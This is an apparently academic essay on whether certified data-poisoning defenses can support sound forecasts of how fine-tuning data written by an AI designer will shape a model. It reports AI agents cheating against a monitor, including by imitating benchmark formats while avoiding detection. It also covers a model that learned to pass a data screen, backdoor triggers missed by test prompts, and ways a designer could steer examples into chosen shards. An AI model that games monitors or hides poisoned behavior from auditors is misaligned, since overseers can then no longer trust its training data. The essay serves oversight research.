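# Certified data-poisoning defenses as a model for trustworthy forecasts of training outcomes

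## What a training-outcome forecast is and when it counts as sound

After a long first round of training on general text, developers usually fine-tune a large language model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, often prompts paired with the responses they want. Fine-tuning largely determines how the model treats its users, and its effects can spread well beyond the examples. A model fine-tuned on data with one narrow flaw sometimes misbehaves broadly, and *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often cannot tell from reading the data whether this will happen. Today they find out by testing the finished model.

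A training-outcome forecast is a prediction, made before the training run, of the trained model's behavior rate. The behavior rate is the share of test prompts on which the model shows a specified behavior, so a model that flatters the user on 30 of 100 test prompts has a behavior rate of 0.3 for flattery. The auditor is the person or trusted process that makes the forecast. The designer is the AI system that writes or selects the training data, and it may know how the auditor will check its work.

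Nobody can yet prove that a training-outcome forecast is right, but some defenses against data poisoning do come with proofs. Data poisoning means changing, adding or removing training examples to alter the trained model's behavior. The proof, called a certificate, gives a lower bound on how many training examples must change before a given output can change. It holds even if the attacker knows the defense in full. An auditor who faces an AI designer would want a forecast with the same property.

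### AI systems already write training data

The problem matters in practice because people no longer write all fine-tuning data. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellows program, describes how agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invented ways to train faults such as deception and sycophancy out of smaller models. The agents produced 1,601 methods, and 74 percent of them used text that the target model had generated.

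In a further experiment, closer to the case that matters here, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to improve and allowed it only to create training data. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets, and brought the model to 65 percent on an automated alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8 reached 72 percent after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 scores slightly lower than Opus 4.8 on a general capability index, so a small dataset written by one AI system can evidently reshape another that is at least as capable.

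The aim there was to improve the model, and the agents mostly behaved honestly. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent reran the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it wrote training data that imitated the format of a benchmark and tried to keep the monitor from noticing. None of these ten got near the top of its leaderboard, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner add that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection. Although the cheating was rare and rather clumsy, an auditor who relies on the designer's good faith has no forecast when the designer acts in bad faith, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

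### How well current forecasts do

One approach forecasts a language model's behavior after fine-tuning from its hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text read so far. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) run the model over the candidate examples before any fine-tuning, keep the hidden state at the end of each example, and average these into one vector per layer. They then put test questions to the same model while adding these averages, multiplied by a strength factor α, to its hidden states. The forecast is how often the altered model shows the behavior. The procedure changes none of the model's weights and takes about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. They call this forecasting task Data2Behavior.

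Wang and colleagues tested it on datasets that instill a preference, such as one for pandas or Ronald Reagan, through examples that seem unrelated to the preference. AI-written text can pass on traits in this way even when people and language models have screened it. The table below shows the results for Qwen3-14B. The last column is a subtraction that Wang and colleagues do not report.

| Preferred item | Rate before fine-tuning | Rate after fine-tuning | Forecast | Error, in points |
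|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% | 4.2 |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 1.8 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% | 76.4 |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% | 79.6 |

Two of these forecasts are good. The Reagan forecast gets the direction right but misses nearly all of the change, and the New York forecast gets the direction wrong. (Fine-tuning on ordinary comparison data also lowered the New York rate, to 0.8 percent, so something other than the hidden preference was affecting it.) The published forecasts are the best results over values of α from 0 to 8. If "best" means closest to the actual outcome, an auditor could not have made these forecasts, because the auditor does not know the outcome yet. The choice of α matters. With an average over four of the Reagan examples, the forecast was 17.6 percent at α = 2 and zero at α = 3, where the model's output starts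 to become nonsense.

Wang and colleagues did not test the method against a designer who knew it, and every example in their preference datasets carried the bias. The method also gives the same forecast for any two datasets with the same average, so it could be reliable for every dataset only if datasets with equal averages always led to similar training outcomes, and there is no reason to expect that.

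In June 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published a more detailed method for preference data, in which each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected response and training makes the chosen kind more likely. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden states down into features, many of which match a concept that a person can name. If a group of features is more active in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones, they predict that training will strengthen it. They tested these predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. Across the whole dataset the fit was close, with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would mean that the predictions account for all the variation in the actual changes. R² fell to 0.58 for predictions about particular kinds of prompt,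 each of which often makes up only about a thousandth of the data.

The weaker, prompt-specific view also turned up the strangest findings. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a plain-language account of the same work, it exposed a habit of praising users for nonsensical physics, which ordinary evaluations had missed because overall sycophancy hardly changed. To test the method, the researchers rewrote the examples for 5 percent of prompts so that the responses mentioned goblins. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, and the method found the cause. This is a fair test of whether the method can find something, but not of whether it can find something an adaptive designer wants to hide. A high R² also puts no limit on the worst single error, which such a designer might look for.

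Other forecasters estimate the outcome from reading the data. Chen, Lee and colleagues assembled more than 5,000 questions of the form "would fine-tuning this model on this dataset significantly increase this failure?", spanning 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. They score forecasters by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster ranks a case where the failure appeared above a case where it did not. Random guessing gives 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked the question. The best system scored 0.801. It has a language model rate how strongly and how broadly the data pushes toward misbehavior, then uses a simple statistical formula to combine the ratings with how often the failure usually occurs and the target model's prior tendency. This score is well above chance but well short of reliable. The researchers leave disguised datasets to future work.

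So far there is little sign that models have privileged insight into their own training. Models forecasting their own outcomes scored 0.448 on that benchmark, slightly worse than guessing, though they were weak forecasters generally. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models toward each of 24 traits and measured what happened to the other 23. The models' own predictions correlated with the outcome at about 0.24, against about 0.35 for predictions by the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. Training small models to predict their own answers after fine-tuning helps when a person could also have guessed the result, but nobody has shown that it helps when the result is surprising.

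In the study by Hunter and colleagues, the best predictor was the result of training different models on the same data. It gave a correlation of 0.71, against 0.58 for instructing the model to show the trait and measuring how its other traits shifted. Chen, Lee and colleagues found less benefit in other models' training runs. A language model that was given the results of weaker models trained on the same data still did worse than their best system, though it may have used good information poorly. Even so, an auditor has reason to take actual training seriously as a source of forecasts.

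None of these studies tested a forecaster against a designer who knew the method and wanted it to fail. The gap matters in practice. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found at Anthropic in October that a model allowed to practice against a data screen could eventually pass it (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, 2026).

### A definition of soundness

A benchmark score is an average over whichever datasets someone chose to assemble. A forecaster that succeeds on 99 datasets out of 100 gets an excellent score, but a designer who has found the one where it fails can submit that dataset every time. So the definition of a sound forecast has to cover each dataset separately.

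Let D be a dataset of N examples. Let A be the training procedure, which includes the starting model, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and everything else except the data itself. A(D) is then the trained model, b(A(D)) is its behavior rate, and F(D) is the auditor's forecast of that rate. The tolerance ε is the largest error the auditor will accept, and the failure probability δ is the largest acceptable chance of a bigger one. The forecast is sound if, for every dataset D that the designer is allowed to submit,

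Pr[ |F(D) − b(A(D))| > ε ] ≤ δ.

If ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a forecast of 0.30 is a claim that the behavior rate will lie between 0.25 and 0.35. On every dataset, the auditor's method may be off by more than 0.05 at most 1% of the time.

The order of moves is part of the definition. The auditor first publishes the training procedure, the test prompts and the rule for computing F. The designer studies these and submits D. Only then does the auditor draw any random numbers the rule needs, for instance to choose which examples go into a sample, and compute F(D), after which the model is trained. The probability is over the auditor's random draws and the randomness in training, such as the order in which the model sees the examples. It is not over datasets, because the designer may have picked the worst one on purpose.

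Several consequences follow from the definition alone, without support from any published result.

If the designer learns the random draws before submitting, the guarantee no longer holds. The auditor would then need the probability that at least one permitted dataset defeats the draws to be at most δ, which is a far stronger requirement than each dataset defeating them with probability at most δ.

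Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee, but the auditor can restore it. If the designer submits k datasets in turn, sees a forecast for each, and keeps whichever forecast suits it, the chance that at least one of the k forecasts is badly wrong can be as high as kδ. With δ = 0.01 and 50 attempts, roughly the number Sonnet 5 made in its 60 hours, that chance can reach one half. If the auditor discards the old forecasts and draws a new one after the designer has committed to a final dataset, the bound returns to δ. This doesn't work if the auditor's rule is deterministic, because a dataset that gets a wrong forecast once will get the same forecast every time.

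Some training procedures rule out sound forecasts unless the tolerance is large. If training on a dataset produces a behavior rate of 0 in half of runs and 0.9 in the other half, no single forecast is within 0.4 of both. The auditor can get a sound forecast at that tolerance only by changing the training procedure A. A forecast of 0.5 with a tolerance of 0.5 is always sound, but it is useless because it covers every possible rate.

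An auditor can also train the model once in isolation, measure it, and use the result as the forecast for the real run. This rehearsal is sound if each run's result falls within ε/2 of some common value with probability at least 1 − δ/2. But it requires a full training run, and it creates the model that the auditor may have hoped to avoid creating. The practical question is how much of the rehearsal the auditor can skip, for example by training on parts of the data, without losing the guarantee.

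Even a sound forecast covers only the test prompts used to measure the behavior rate b. A trigger is an input feature that switches on a behavior the model otherwise does not show. If no test prompt contains the trigger, b can be zero and a forecast of zero can be correct, even though the model misbehaves whenever a user supplies the trigger.

### What a poisoning certificate proves instead

Every certificate rests on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may do. The defense in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) takes a vote over models trained on disjoint parts of the data. Its threat model lets the attacker insert or delete a bounded number of training examples. Altering an image or its label counts as one deletion and one insertion. The certified radius is the largest number of changes that the certificate covers. For at least half of the test images, the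 defense certified the output against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and against nine on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs.

In symbols, let g(D, x) be the output that a system trained on D gives for the input x. A certificate of radius r establishes that

g(D′, x) = g(D, x) for every D′ within r insertions or deletions of D.

A certificate guarantees that changing a few training examples cannot alter a given output. The auditor needs to know whether a dataset will produce a particular behavior, and neither claim implies the other. Suppose a designer writes every training example to make the model flatter its users, and the training works. A certificate of radius nine on a flattering answer may still be valid, because inserting or deleting up to nine examples would leave the flattery in place. The proof would apply equally to an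 honest answer. Conversely, an auditor may correctly forecast a behavior rate for a model whose every output would flip if one example changed.

Certificates suit the setting that poisoning researchers had in mind, where a defender has gathered a large dataset, an attacker has tampered with a little of it, and the output to protect is the one that the untampered data would have given. When a designer writes the whole dataset, no untampered version exists. A certificate with a radius large enough to cover every dataset the designer might submit would establish that the output on x is the same for all of them. Fine-tuning would then have no effect on x whatever the data, which would defeat its purpose. If certified defenses can help the auditor, it must be through the way their proofs work, and in particular through what one can conclude by comparing many models trained on different parts of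 the same dataset.

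## Voting over models trained on disjoint parts of the data

Deep Partition Aggregation has the simplest proof of any certified poisoning defense, and several later methods build on it. Levine and Feizi split the training data into k disjoint shards, train one model on each, and have the models vote. An attacker who inserts or deletes one example changes only one shard, and therefore at most one vote.

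### From a dataset to a vote

A hash function turns each example into a whole number, and the remainder after dividing that number by k determines the example's shard. For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values as the hash. They sort the examples within each shard, so that the order in which the data arrived makes no difference, and train a model on each shard with a fixed random seed. Training is therefore deterministic, meaning that the same shard always produces the same model. At test time each model votes for a class, and if two classes tie, the one with the lower number wins.

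The hash must depend only on the example itself, so that no change elsewhere in the dataset can move that example to a different shard. Suppose the defender instead assigned the first thousand examples to shard 1, the next thousand to shard 2, and so on. An attacker who inserted one example at the front would push one example across each boundary, changing every shard. A rule that used the total number of examples would have a similar weakness.

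An attacker who knows the hash can choose which shard each poisoned example lands in. This doesn't weaken the certificate, because the proof allows for the worst choice. But a designer who writes the whole dataset could use the hash to place every example that teaches flattery in 24 of 50 shards. The vote might then come out 26 to 24 against flattery, while a model trained on the full dataset would learn from all of those examples.

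Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, hash each image using a weighted sum of its pixel values, with weights drawn at random to make collisions rare and manipulation harder. If an auditor drew the weights after the designer submitted the data, the designer could no longer aim at particular shards. The theorem below would still hold for whatever weights were drawn.

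### The theorem and its proof

Let v_c be the number of shard models that vote for class c on the input x, and let c be the winner. Levine and Feizi's Theorem 1 gives the certified radius

r = ⌊ ( v_c − max over c′ ≠ c of [ v_c′ + 1(c′ < c) ] ) / 2 ⌋.

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The term 1(c′ < c) equals 1 if the rival class c′ has a lower number than the winner c, and 0 otherwise. It accounts for ties, which go to the class with the lower number. The theorem states that the vote on x is still c for every dataset that differs from the original by at most r insertions or deletions.

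The guarantee holds because each inserted or deleted example belongs to exactly one shard, so at most r shards change. Every other shard yields the same model and therefore the same vote. The winner c loses at most r votes and a rival c′ gains at most r, so c's lead over that rival shrinks by at most 2r. By the definition of r, the original lead was at least 2r + 1(c′ < c). The remaining lead is therefore at least 1 over a rival with a lower number and at least 0 over one with a higher number, and c wins in both cases.

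Suppose 50 shard models each answer a test prompt, and a fixed rule sorts the answers into "not flattering" (class 0) and "flattering" (class 1). If the vote is 38 to 12 for "not flattering", the lead is 26 and the certified radius is 13. Thirteen changed examples could at worst make the vote 25 to 25, and class 0 wins the tie. If the class numbers were swapped, "flattering" would win the tie, and the formula would give a radius of ⌊25/2⌋ = 12.

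Editing a training example can change two votes, because an edit counts as a deletion and an insertion, and the hash may send the new version to a different shard. A radius of 13 therefore covers six edits. If the hash ignores the part that the attacker edits, both versions fall in the same shard and one edit can change at most one vote. Levine and Feizi use such a hash in a variant for attackers who can alter labels but not images.

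The proof assumes nothing about the data, the type of model or the attacker's method, but it covers only the output of the vote. Levine and Feizi intended people to use the ensemble itself. The auditor has to forecast the behavior of a single model trained on all the shards together, which the proof does not cover.

### The results from 2020

Levine and Feizi tested the method with small image networks trained from scratch. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show what happens as shards shrink. The median radius in the table is the largest number of changes at which the vote is still correct and certified for half of the test images. No radius can exceed k/2, and the last column, calculated from their results, gives the median radius as a share of that maximum.

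| Dataset | Shards | Images per shard | Accuracy of one shard model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 75% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | – |
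| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 8% |

On MNIST, 3,000 models that are each wrong about half the time still vote correctly on 93 percent of images. CIFAR-10's photographs are harder to classify, and with 1,000 shards the vote is wrong on more than half of them, so there is no median radius.

The variant for altered labels did far better on CIFAR-10. The attacker cannot change the images in this variant, so Levine and Feizi first trained a feature extractor on all of them without labels, and each shard model only had to learn which features went with which label. With 1,000 shards, the vote's accuracy rose from 44.5 to 89.0 percent, and the median radius was 392 altered labels. Fine-tuning a language model resembles this case more than it resembles training from scratch, because the starting model already has most of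 the abilities it needs and the designer's data cannot change what it learned earlier. Small shards may therefore be more informative for fine-tuning than the table suggests, at least for behaviors the starting model is already close to showing.

### Getting more out of the same votes

Two later methods give stronger certificates by counting the votes more carefully. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) introduces Finite Aggregation, which lets the training sets overlap. The method cuts the data into kd small pieces and copies each piece into d of kd training sets. As before, each set holds about 1/k of the data, and each example reaches 1/k of the models.

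With disjoint shards, the defender must assume that each changed example turns a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up. With overlapping sets, each example reaches a known group of d models, and the defender can check how that group votes now. A model that already votes for the runner-up can do no further damage. On a scale where the worst possible damage is 2, one changed example costs at most

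1 + (share of its group voting for the winner) − (share voting for the runner-up).

If a group of four models casts two votes for the winner, one for the runner-up and one for some other class, its impact is 1 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 1.25. The certificate adds up the largest group impacts, one for each changed example. Since no group's impact exceeds 2, the bound is never weaker than the plain one for the same votes. It is often not much stronger, because groups that vote unanimously for the winner still have an impact of 2 and are counted first.

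Finite Aggregation modestly raised the certified fraction, which is the share of test images on which the vote is both correct and certified against a given number of changes. The gains were up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on traffic signs. These best results used d = 32, which means training 32 times as many models.

In *Run-Off Election*, Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) noticed that votes for classes outside the top two do nothing to protect the winner. Their method uses two rounds of voting and needs no extra training. The first round picks the two classes with the most votes. In the second, every model votes for whichever of those two it scores higher.

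Suppose 50 shard models cast 20 votes for the winner, 15 for the runner-up and 15 for other classes. The plain radius is 2. If 12 of the last 15 models score the winner above the runner-up and the other 3 do the reverse, the second round ends 32 to 18, and the radius can rise to 7.

The attacker can also eliminate the winner in the first round by lifting two classes above it, or bring a third class into the run-off and make it win. Rezaei and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the number of changes to the training data that each route requires, and use the smallest bound for the certificate. Adding the run-off to Deep Partition Aggregation improved the certified fraction by up to 4.73 percentage points on MNIST, 3.14 on CIFAR-10 and 3.18 on traffic signs. Accuracy on unpoisoned data fell slightly, because models that are inaccurate on a particular image now influence the result.

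They also report a much larger gain of 27.68 points over Finite Aggregation on CIFAR-10, but most of it comes from training 32 models on each shard with different random seeds and averaging their scores. Adding the run-off to this stronger baseline improved the CIFAR-10 results by at most 3.70 points. Evidently, reducing the randomness of the shard models can matter more than a better voting rule.

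### Looking inside the shard models

All these certificates treat a shard model as a black box and assume that changing one example might flip its vote. That is very cautious for a model trained on thousands of examples. EnsembleCert, from *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026), instead calculates the smallest number of label changes that would move each shard's vote to each class. It then finds the combination of vote changes that would alter the overall result with the fewest label changes. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which a computer can solve quickly in this case.

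The difference can be large. If ten shards vote 8 to 2 and ties go to the original winner, an attacker has to switch four majority shards to change the result, so the black-box radius is 3. If each of the eight majority shards needs 40 altered labels before its vote switches, switching four takes 160, and the radius becomes 159.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that more shards do not always give more robustness. On CIFAR-10, the median radius fell from 219 altered labels with ten shards to 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it fell from 356 with 12 shards to 82 with 1,200. These results used strong regularization, a penalty in training that keeps a model from relying heavily on a few examples. With very weak regularization, more shards increased robustness. Splitting the data into more shards therefore helps when the individual models are fragile, but reduces robustness when each model is already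 hard to sway.

The comparison uses the same type of model throughout, so it does not show that ten shards beat the best earlier result with many shards. Levine and Feizi had certified a median of 392 altered labels on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 shards and a different classifier. Their median is also stricter, because it includes misclassified images as failures, while EnsembleCert's leaves them out. Still, in several tests by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, a single model trained on all the data had a higher certified accuracy than the corresponding ensemble. On CIFAR-10, some images remained certified for such a model with up to 1,000 altered labels, or 2 percent of the training set, whereas a black-box vote over 1,000 shards can certify at most 500.

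This approach is not yet available for language models. EnsembleCert covers only altered labels, not insertions or deletions. Its main results rely on extremely wide networks behaving like a simpler class of models, and they are exact only in the limit of infinite width. For ordinary networks, Mohgaonkar and colleagues must use much looser bounds on how far training could move the model's parameters. An auditor who fine-tunes language models on shards today would have only the black-box certificate.

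### How many shards to use

The trade-off under a black-box certificate fits in one line. If m is the winner's lead as a share of all votes, the radius is about

r ≈ k · m / 2.

Increasing the number of shards, k, leaves fewer examples in each, which makes the models worse and usually lowers the lead, m. Doubling k increases the radius only if m stays above half its previous value. In Levine and Feizi's MNIST tests, going from 1,200 to 3,000 shards multiplied k by 2.5 and cut the median lead from about 0.75 to 0.34, so the radius grew a little. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 shards multiplied k by five and cut the lead from 0.36 to 0.04, so the radius fell.

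Wang and Feizi studied the trade-off on a larger scale, with 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes. A single model classified 52.5 percent of test images correctly, compared with 35.9 percent for a vote over three shards and 18.3 percent for a vote over sixteen. When the right class only had to be among the top 100 guesses, the same three systems scored 97.0, 92.7 and 83.2 percent. The shard models were narrower than the single model, but this explains little of the loss, because halving the width of a model trained on the full dataset lowered accuracy by less than two points.

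The vote also added little accuracy. With three shards, single models scored 32.9 percent and the vote scored only three points higher. Wang and Feizi conclude that the number of shards should not exceed the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples one model needs to do the task well. A defender can estimate this limit by training a few models on small fractions of the data, without building the whole ensemble.

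### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The same ratio may limit every defense, not just those that vote over shards. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose that if a task needs n clean examples, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. Here n is the smallest number of clean examples from which some learning method predicts the right answer for a given input with at least a fixed probability. They conjecture that for any learning method, an attacker who knows the true data distribution can reduce the method's accuracy on that input to that of guessing by inserting or removing, on average, at most a constant times N/n examples.

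If one example in n is poisoned, a random draw of n examples contains one poisoned example on average. A learner that needs n clean examples will therefore often not get them.

Wang and colleagues prove matching rates for three idealized tasks, under mild conditions that make the learner actually depend on its data:

- **Matching labels to clusters.** The inputs already fall into K perfectly separated clusters, and only the label of each cluster is unknown. Learning takes on the order of K examples, and poisoning about 1/K of the data defeats any defense.
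- **Memorizing unrelated items.** There are M inputs whose labels have nothing to do with one another. Learning takes on the order of M examples, and the lethal share is about 1/M.
- **Separating round clouds of points.** Each class follows a bell-shaped distribution around its own center. The closer together the two nearest centers seem from the test input, the more examples a learner needs and the fewer poisoned ones it tolerates.

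They also prove two general facts about telling distributions apart. Let δ be the total variation distance between two distributions, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence takes at least on the order of 1/δ examples. An attacker can make N examples from one look exactly like N from the other by changing δN of them on average. These facts support the conjecture without proving it, because the first gives only a minimum for n. If a task needs far more than 1/δ examples, this attack changes far more than N/n examples.

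A calculation that is not in the paper shows that such tasks exist. Suppose a learner only has to find out which of two labels is more common for one input, and that label has probability 0.51. The learner needs about 4,100 examples to be right 90 percent of the time, so a dataset of a million examples has N/n ≈ 244. But in a million examples the more common label leads by about 20,000. To reduce a simple majority count to guessing, an attacker has to erase that lead about half the time, which takes roughly 10,000 changes on average, or 40 times N/n. This factor grows as the preference gets weaker, so the conjecture cannot hold with a single constant for all tasks. It fits tasks that can be learned from a few decisive examples, but the true tolerance can be closer to N/√n when each example gives only weak evidence.

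Where the conjecture holds, voting over shards is nearly the best possible defense. If one model needs n examples to give a clear lead to the right answer, N/n shards of that size give a radius on the order of N/n, which matches the conjectured ceiling up to a constant factor. The way to strengthen the certificate is therefore to use a learner that needs less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding automatically distorted copies of the images to training. At similar accuracy, the certified radius roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on traffic signs.

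In an extreme case, Levine and Feizi built a classifier for handwritten 1s and 7s that first sorts all the images into two clusters without using labels. A single label is then nearly enough to learn from, so each shard held just one. The vote classified 95.5 percent of test images correctly, and all of those classifications remained certified with 5,952 of the 13,007 labels altered.

### Behaviors that need much data to appear

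If a behavior appears only after a model has trained on at least n of the designer's examples, we can derive a bound on the radius from Theorem 1. Each shard must hold at least n examples for its model to show the behavior, so there can be at most N/n shards, and the radius is at most N/(2n). The best dataset that Sonnet 5 wrote for the early Opus 4.8 had about 2,400 examples. If a behavior needed 800 of them, an auditor could use at most three shards, and even a unanimous vote would have a radius of 1. If the conjecture carries over from classification to behavior, no other defense could improve on this by more than a constant factor.

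Smaller shards would restore the certified radius but make the forecast wrong. With 48 shards of 50 examples each, no shard model would show the behavior, so the vote would be 48 to 0 for its absence, with a certified radius of 24. The certificate would be valid, since no 24 changes could change the outcome of the vote, but the model trained on the full data would still show the behavior.

Wang and Feizi observed something close to this. They trained models on photographs, a small share of which were poisoned to teach the model to give one fixed answer whenever a trigger was present, and measured how often the trigger worked. Each shard had roughly the same percentage of poisoned images as the full dataset, but far fewer in total.

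| Trigger | Poisoned images | Single model | Vote over 3 shards | Vote over 16 shards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint | 1,281 (0.1%) | 67.4% | 15.5% | 0.4% |
| Faint | 3,843 (0.3%) | 80.9% | 75.0% | 2.1% |
| Conspicuous | 32 (0.0025%) | 70.3% | 54.2% | 22.5% |
| Conspicuous | 1,281 (0.1%) | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.0% |

This helps a defender, because the vote resists far more poisoned images than its certificate covers. But an auditor who used the vote over 16 shards as a forecast would have predicted that the trigger would work 0.4 percent of the time on a model where it worked 67 percent of the time.

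The size gap compares the full-data model with the average rate of the subset models, so it is not exactly the difference between those two figures. A vote hides any behavior that only a minority of shard models show, so the average may have been well above 0.4 percent. The shard models were also narrower than the single model. An auditor can avoid both problems by recording each shard model's behavior rate instead of taking a vote, and by using the same architecture throughout. But if a behavior needs more examples than a shard holds, its rate will be near zero in every shard model, and random samples of the same size would miss it too.

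## Averaging over models trained on random samples of the data

If the auditor draws random samples after the designer submits the data and trains a model on each, the designer cannot aim examples at particular models. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* that a vote over models trained on random samples has a certificate too. Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, is a standard technique from the 1990s. Each model trains on s examples drawn at random with replacement from the N in the dataset, so the same example can be drawn more than once.

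### The chance that a sample contains a changed example

A simple bound underlies the certificate, and it applies to behavior rates as well as votes. The derivation takes only a few lines. Suppose someone replaces r of the N examples. Draw s positions at random and train one model on the original examples in those positions and another on the altered ones. With probability (1 − r/N)^s, none of the drawn positions holds a replaced example. The two training sets are then identical, and so is the expected behavior rate. Otherwise, the two rates differ by at most 1, because a rate lies between 0 and 1. The average behavior rate over all possible samples therefore moves by at most

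q = 1 − (1 − r/N)^s.

The table gives q for a dataset of 50,000 examples.

| Examples per sample (s) | 5 replaced | 50 replaced | 500 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.634 |
| 500 | 0.049 | 0.394 | 0.993 |
| 5,000 | 0.393 | 0.993 | 1.000 |

If 50 examples are replaced and each model trains on 100, the average rate can move by at most 0.095, whatever the replacements contain. With 5,000 examples per model, nearly every sample contains a replaced one, and the bound rules out almost no change in the rate. When r of the N examples in the dataset are replaced, a sample of s examples contains s·r/N replaced ones on average, and the bound is useful only while that number is well below 1.

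*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) proves more generally that, for pure sampling, every measure of distance in a broad family depends only on the chance of drawing a changed example. Choosing a different measure therefore cannot improve the bound.

*A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves certificates for any random selection scheme that meets certain conditions. Drawing without replacement changes the numbers only slightly. With five replaced examples and samples of 5,000, q rises from 0.393 to 0.410.

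### The bagging certificate

In a vote, the attacker can gain twice from each affected sample, since the winner loses a vote and the runner-up picks it up. The winner's lead must therefore exceed 2q. Let p₁ be a lower bound on the probability that a model trained on a random sample gives the winning answer, and p₂ an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. Apart from a negligible rounding term, Theorem 1 of Jia and colleagues certifies the answer against r insertions, deletions or edits if

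(n′/N)^s − 2·((max(N, n′) − r)/N)^s + 1 < p₁ − p₂

for every possible size n′ of the altered dataset, from N − r to N + r. It follows from their analysis that for any r small enough to certify, the left side is largest when n′ = N, which means that the attacker replaces examples without changing their number. The condition then reduces to 2q < p₁ − p₂.

Suppose N = 50,000 and s = 500, and the winner has 80 percent of the votes and the runner-up 10 percent. The lead of 0.7 certifies the answer against up to 43 replaced examples. With samples of 100 and the same lead, the radius would be 214.

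The proof has to cover every learning algorithm that could have produced the observed votes. It finds the worst one with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the best way to tell two probability distributions apart. If the attacker only replaces examples, samples containing only unchanged examples are as likely after the attack as before. Samples containing an example the attacker removed can no longer occur, and samples containing one of the attacker's own examples become possible. In the worst case, the models trained on the lost samples all voted for the winner, and the models trained on the new samples all vote for the runner-up. The winner's share of the vote then falls by q and the runner-up's rises by q.

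Jia and colleagues also show that the radius is tight. For any larger number of changes, some learning algorithm with the same vote probabilities would let an attacker overturn the result or force a tie. A better certificate would need information about how the models learn.

They trained 1,000 models on samples of 100 MNIST images each. The vote was correct and certified against 100 arbitrary changes for 91.1 percent of test images. By the formula above, a sample contains at least one of the 100 changed images with probability 0.154, so the winner's lead on those test images must have been more than 0.31. On the easier task of telling 1s from 7s, they used samples of 50, and the vote was correct and certified against 50 changes for 96.95 percent of test images. Earlier certificates based on noise or on differentially private training, which limits the influence of each example, covered no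 test images against that many changes.

Larger samples made the vote more accurate on clean data, but its certified accuracy fell faster as the number of changes grew. Jia and colleagues eased this trade-off on CIFAR-10 by starting from a network already trained on other images, which raised certified accuracy considerably with only 100 photographs per model. The result assumes that nobody poisoned the earlier training, and an auditor of fine-tuning data has to make the same assumption about the starting model.

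### Worst-case shift and sampling error

The certificate describes an ideal vote among models trained on all N^s possible samples, but a defender can train models on only some of them. Uncertainty therefore comes from both the attacker's worst possible effect and the finite number of models.

Jia and colleagues handle the second with Clopper–Pearson intervals, which give confidence bounds for a probability estimated from a count. They split a total failure probability of 0.001 evenly across the 10,000 test images, so all the certificates hold at once with probability at least 0.999. If the bounds for the top two answers overlap, the method abstains.

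By their formulas, training fewer models gives a smaller radius. With their CIFAR-10 settings, N = 50,000 and s = 500, a unanimous vote has a radius of 69 in the ideal ensemble, 65 with 1,000 trained models, and 21 with 50. The radius drops so far with 50 models because 50 votes are too few to rule out that a sizable minority of models trained on the undrawn samples would vote differently.

For a behavior rate, the auditor can use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent numbers between 0 and 1. With M models, the measured average lies within

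√( ln(2/δ) / (2M) )

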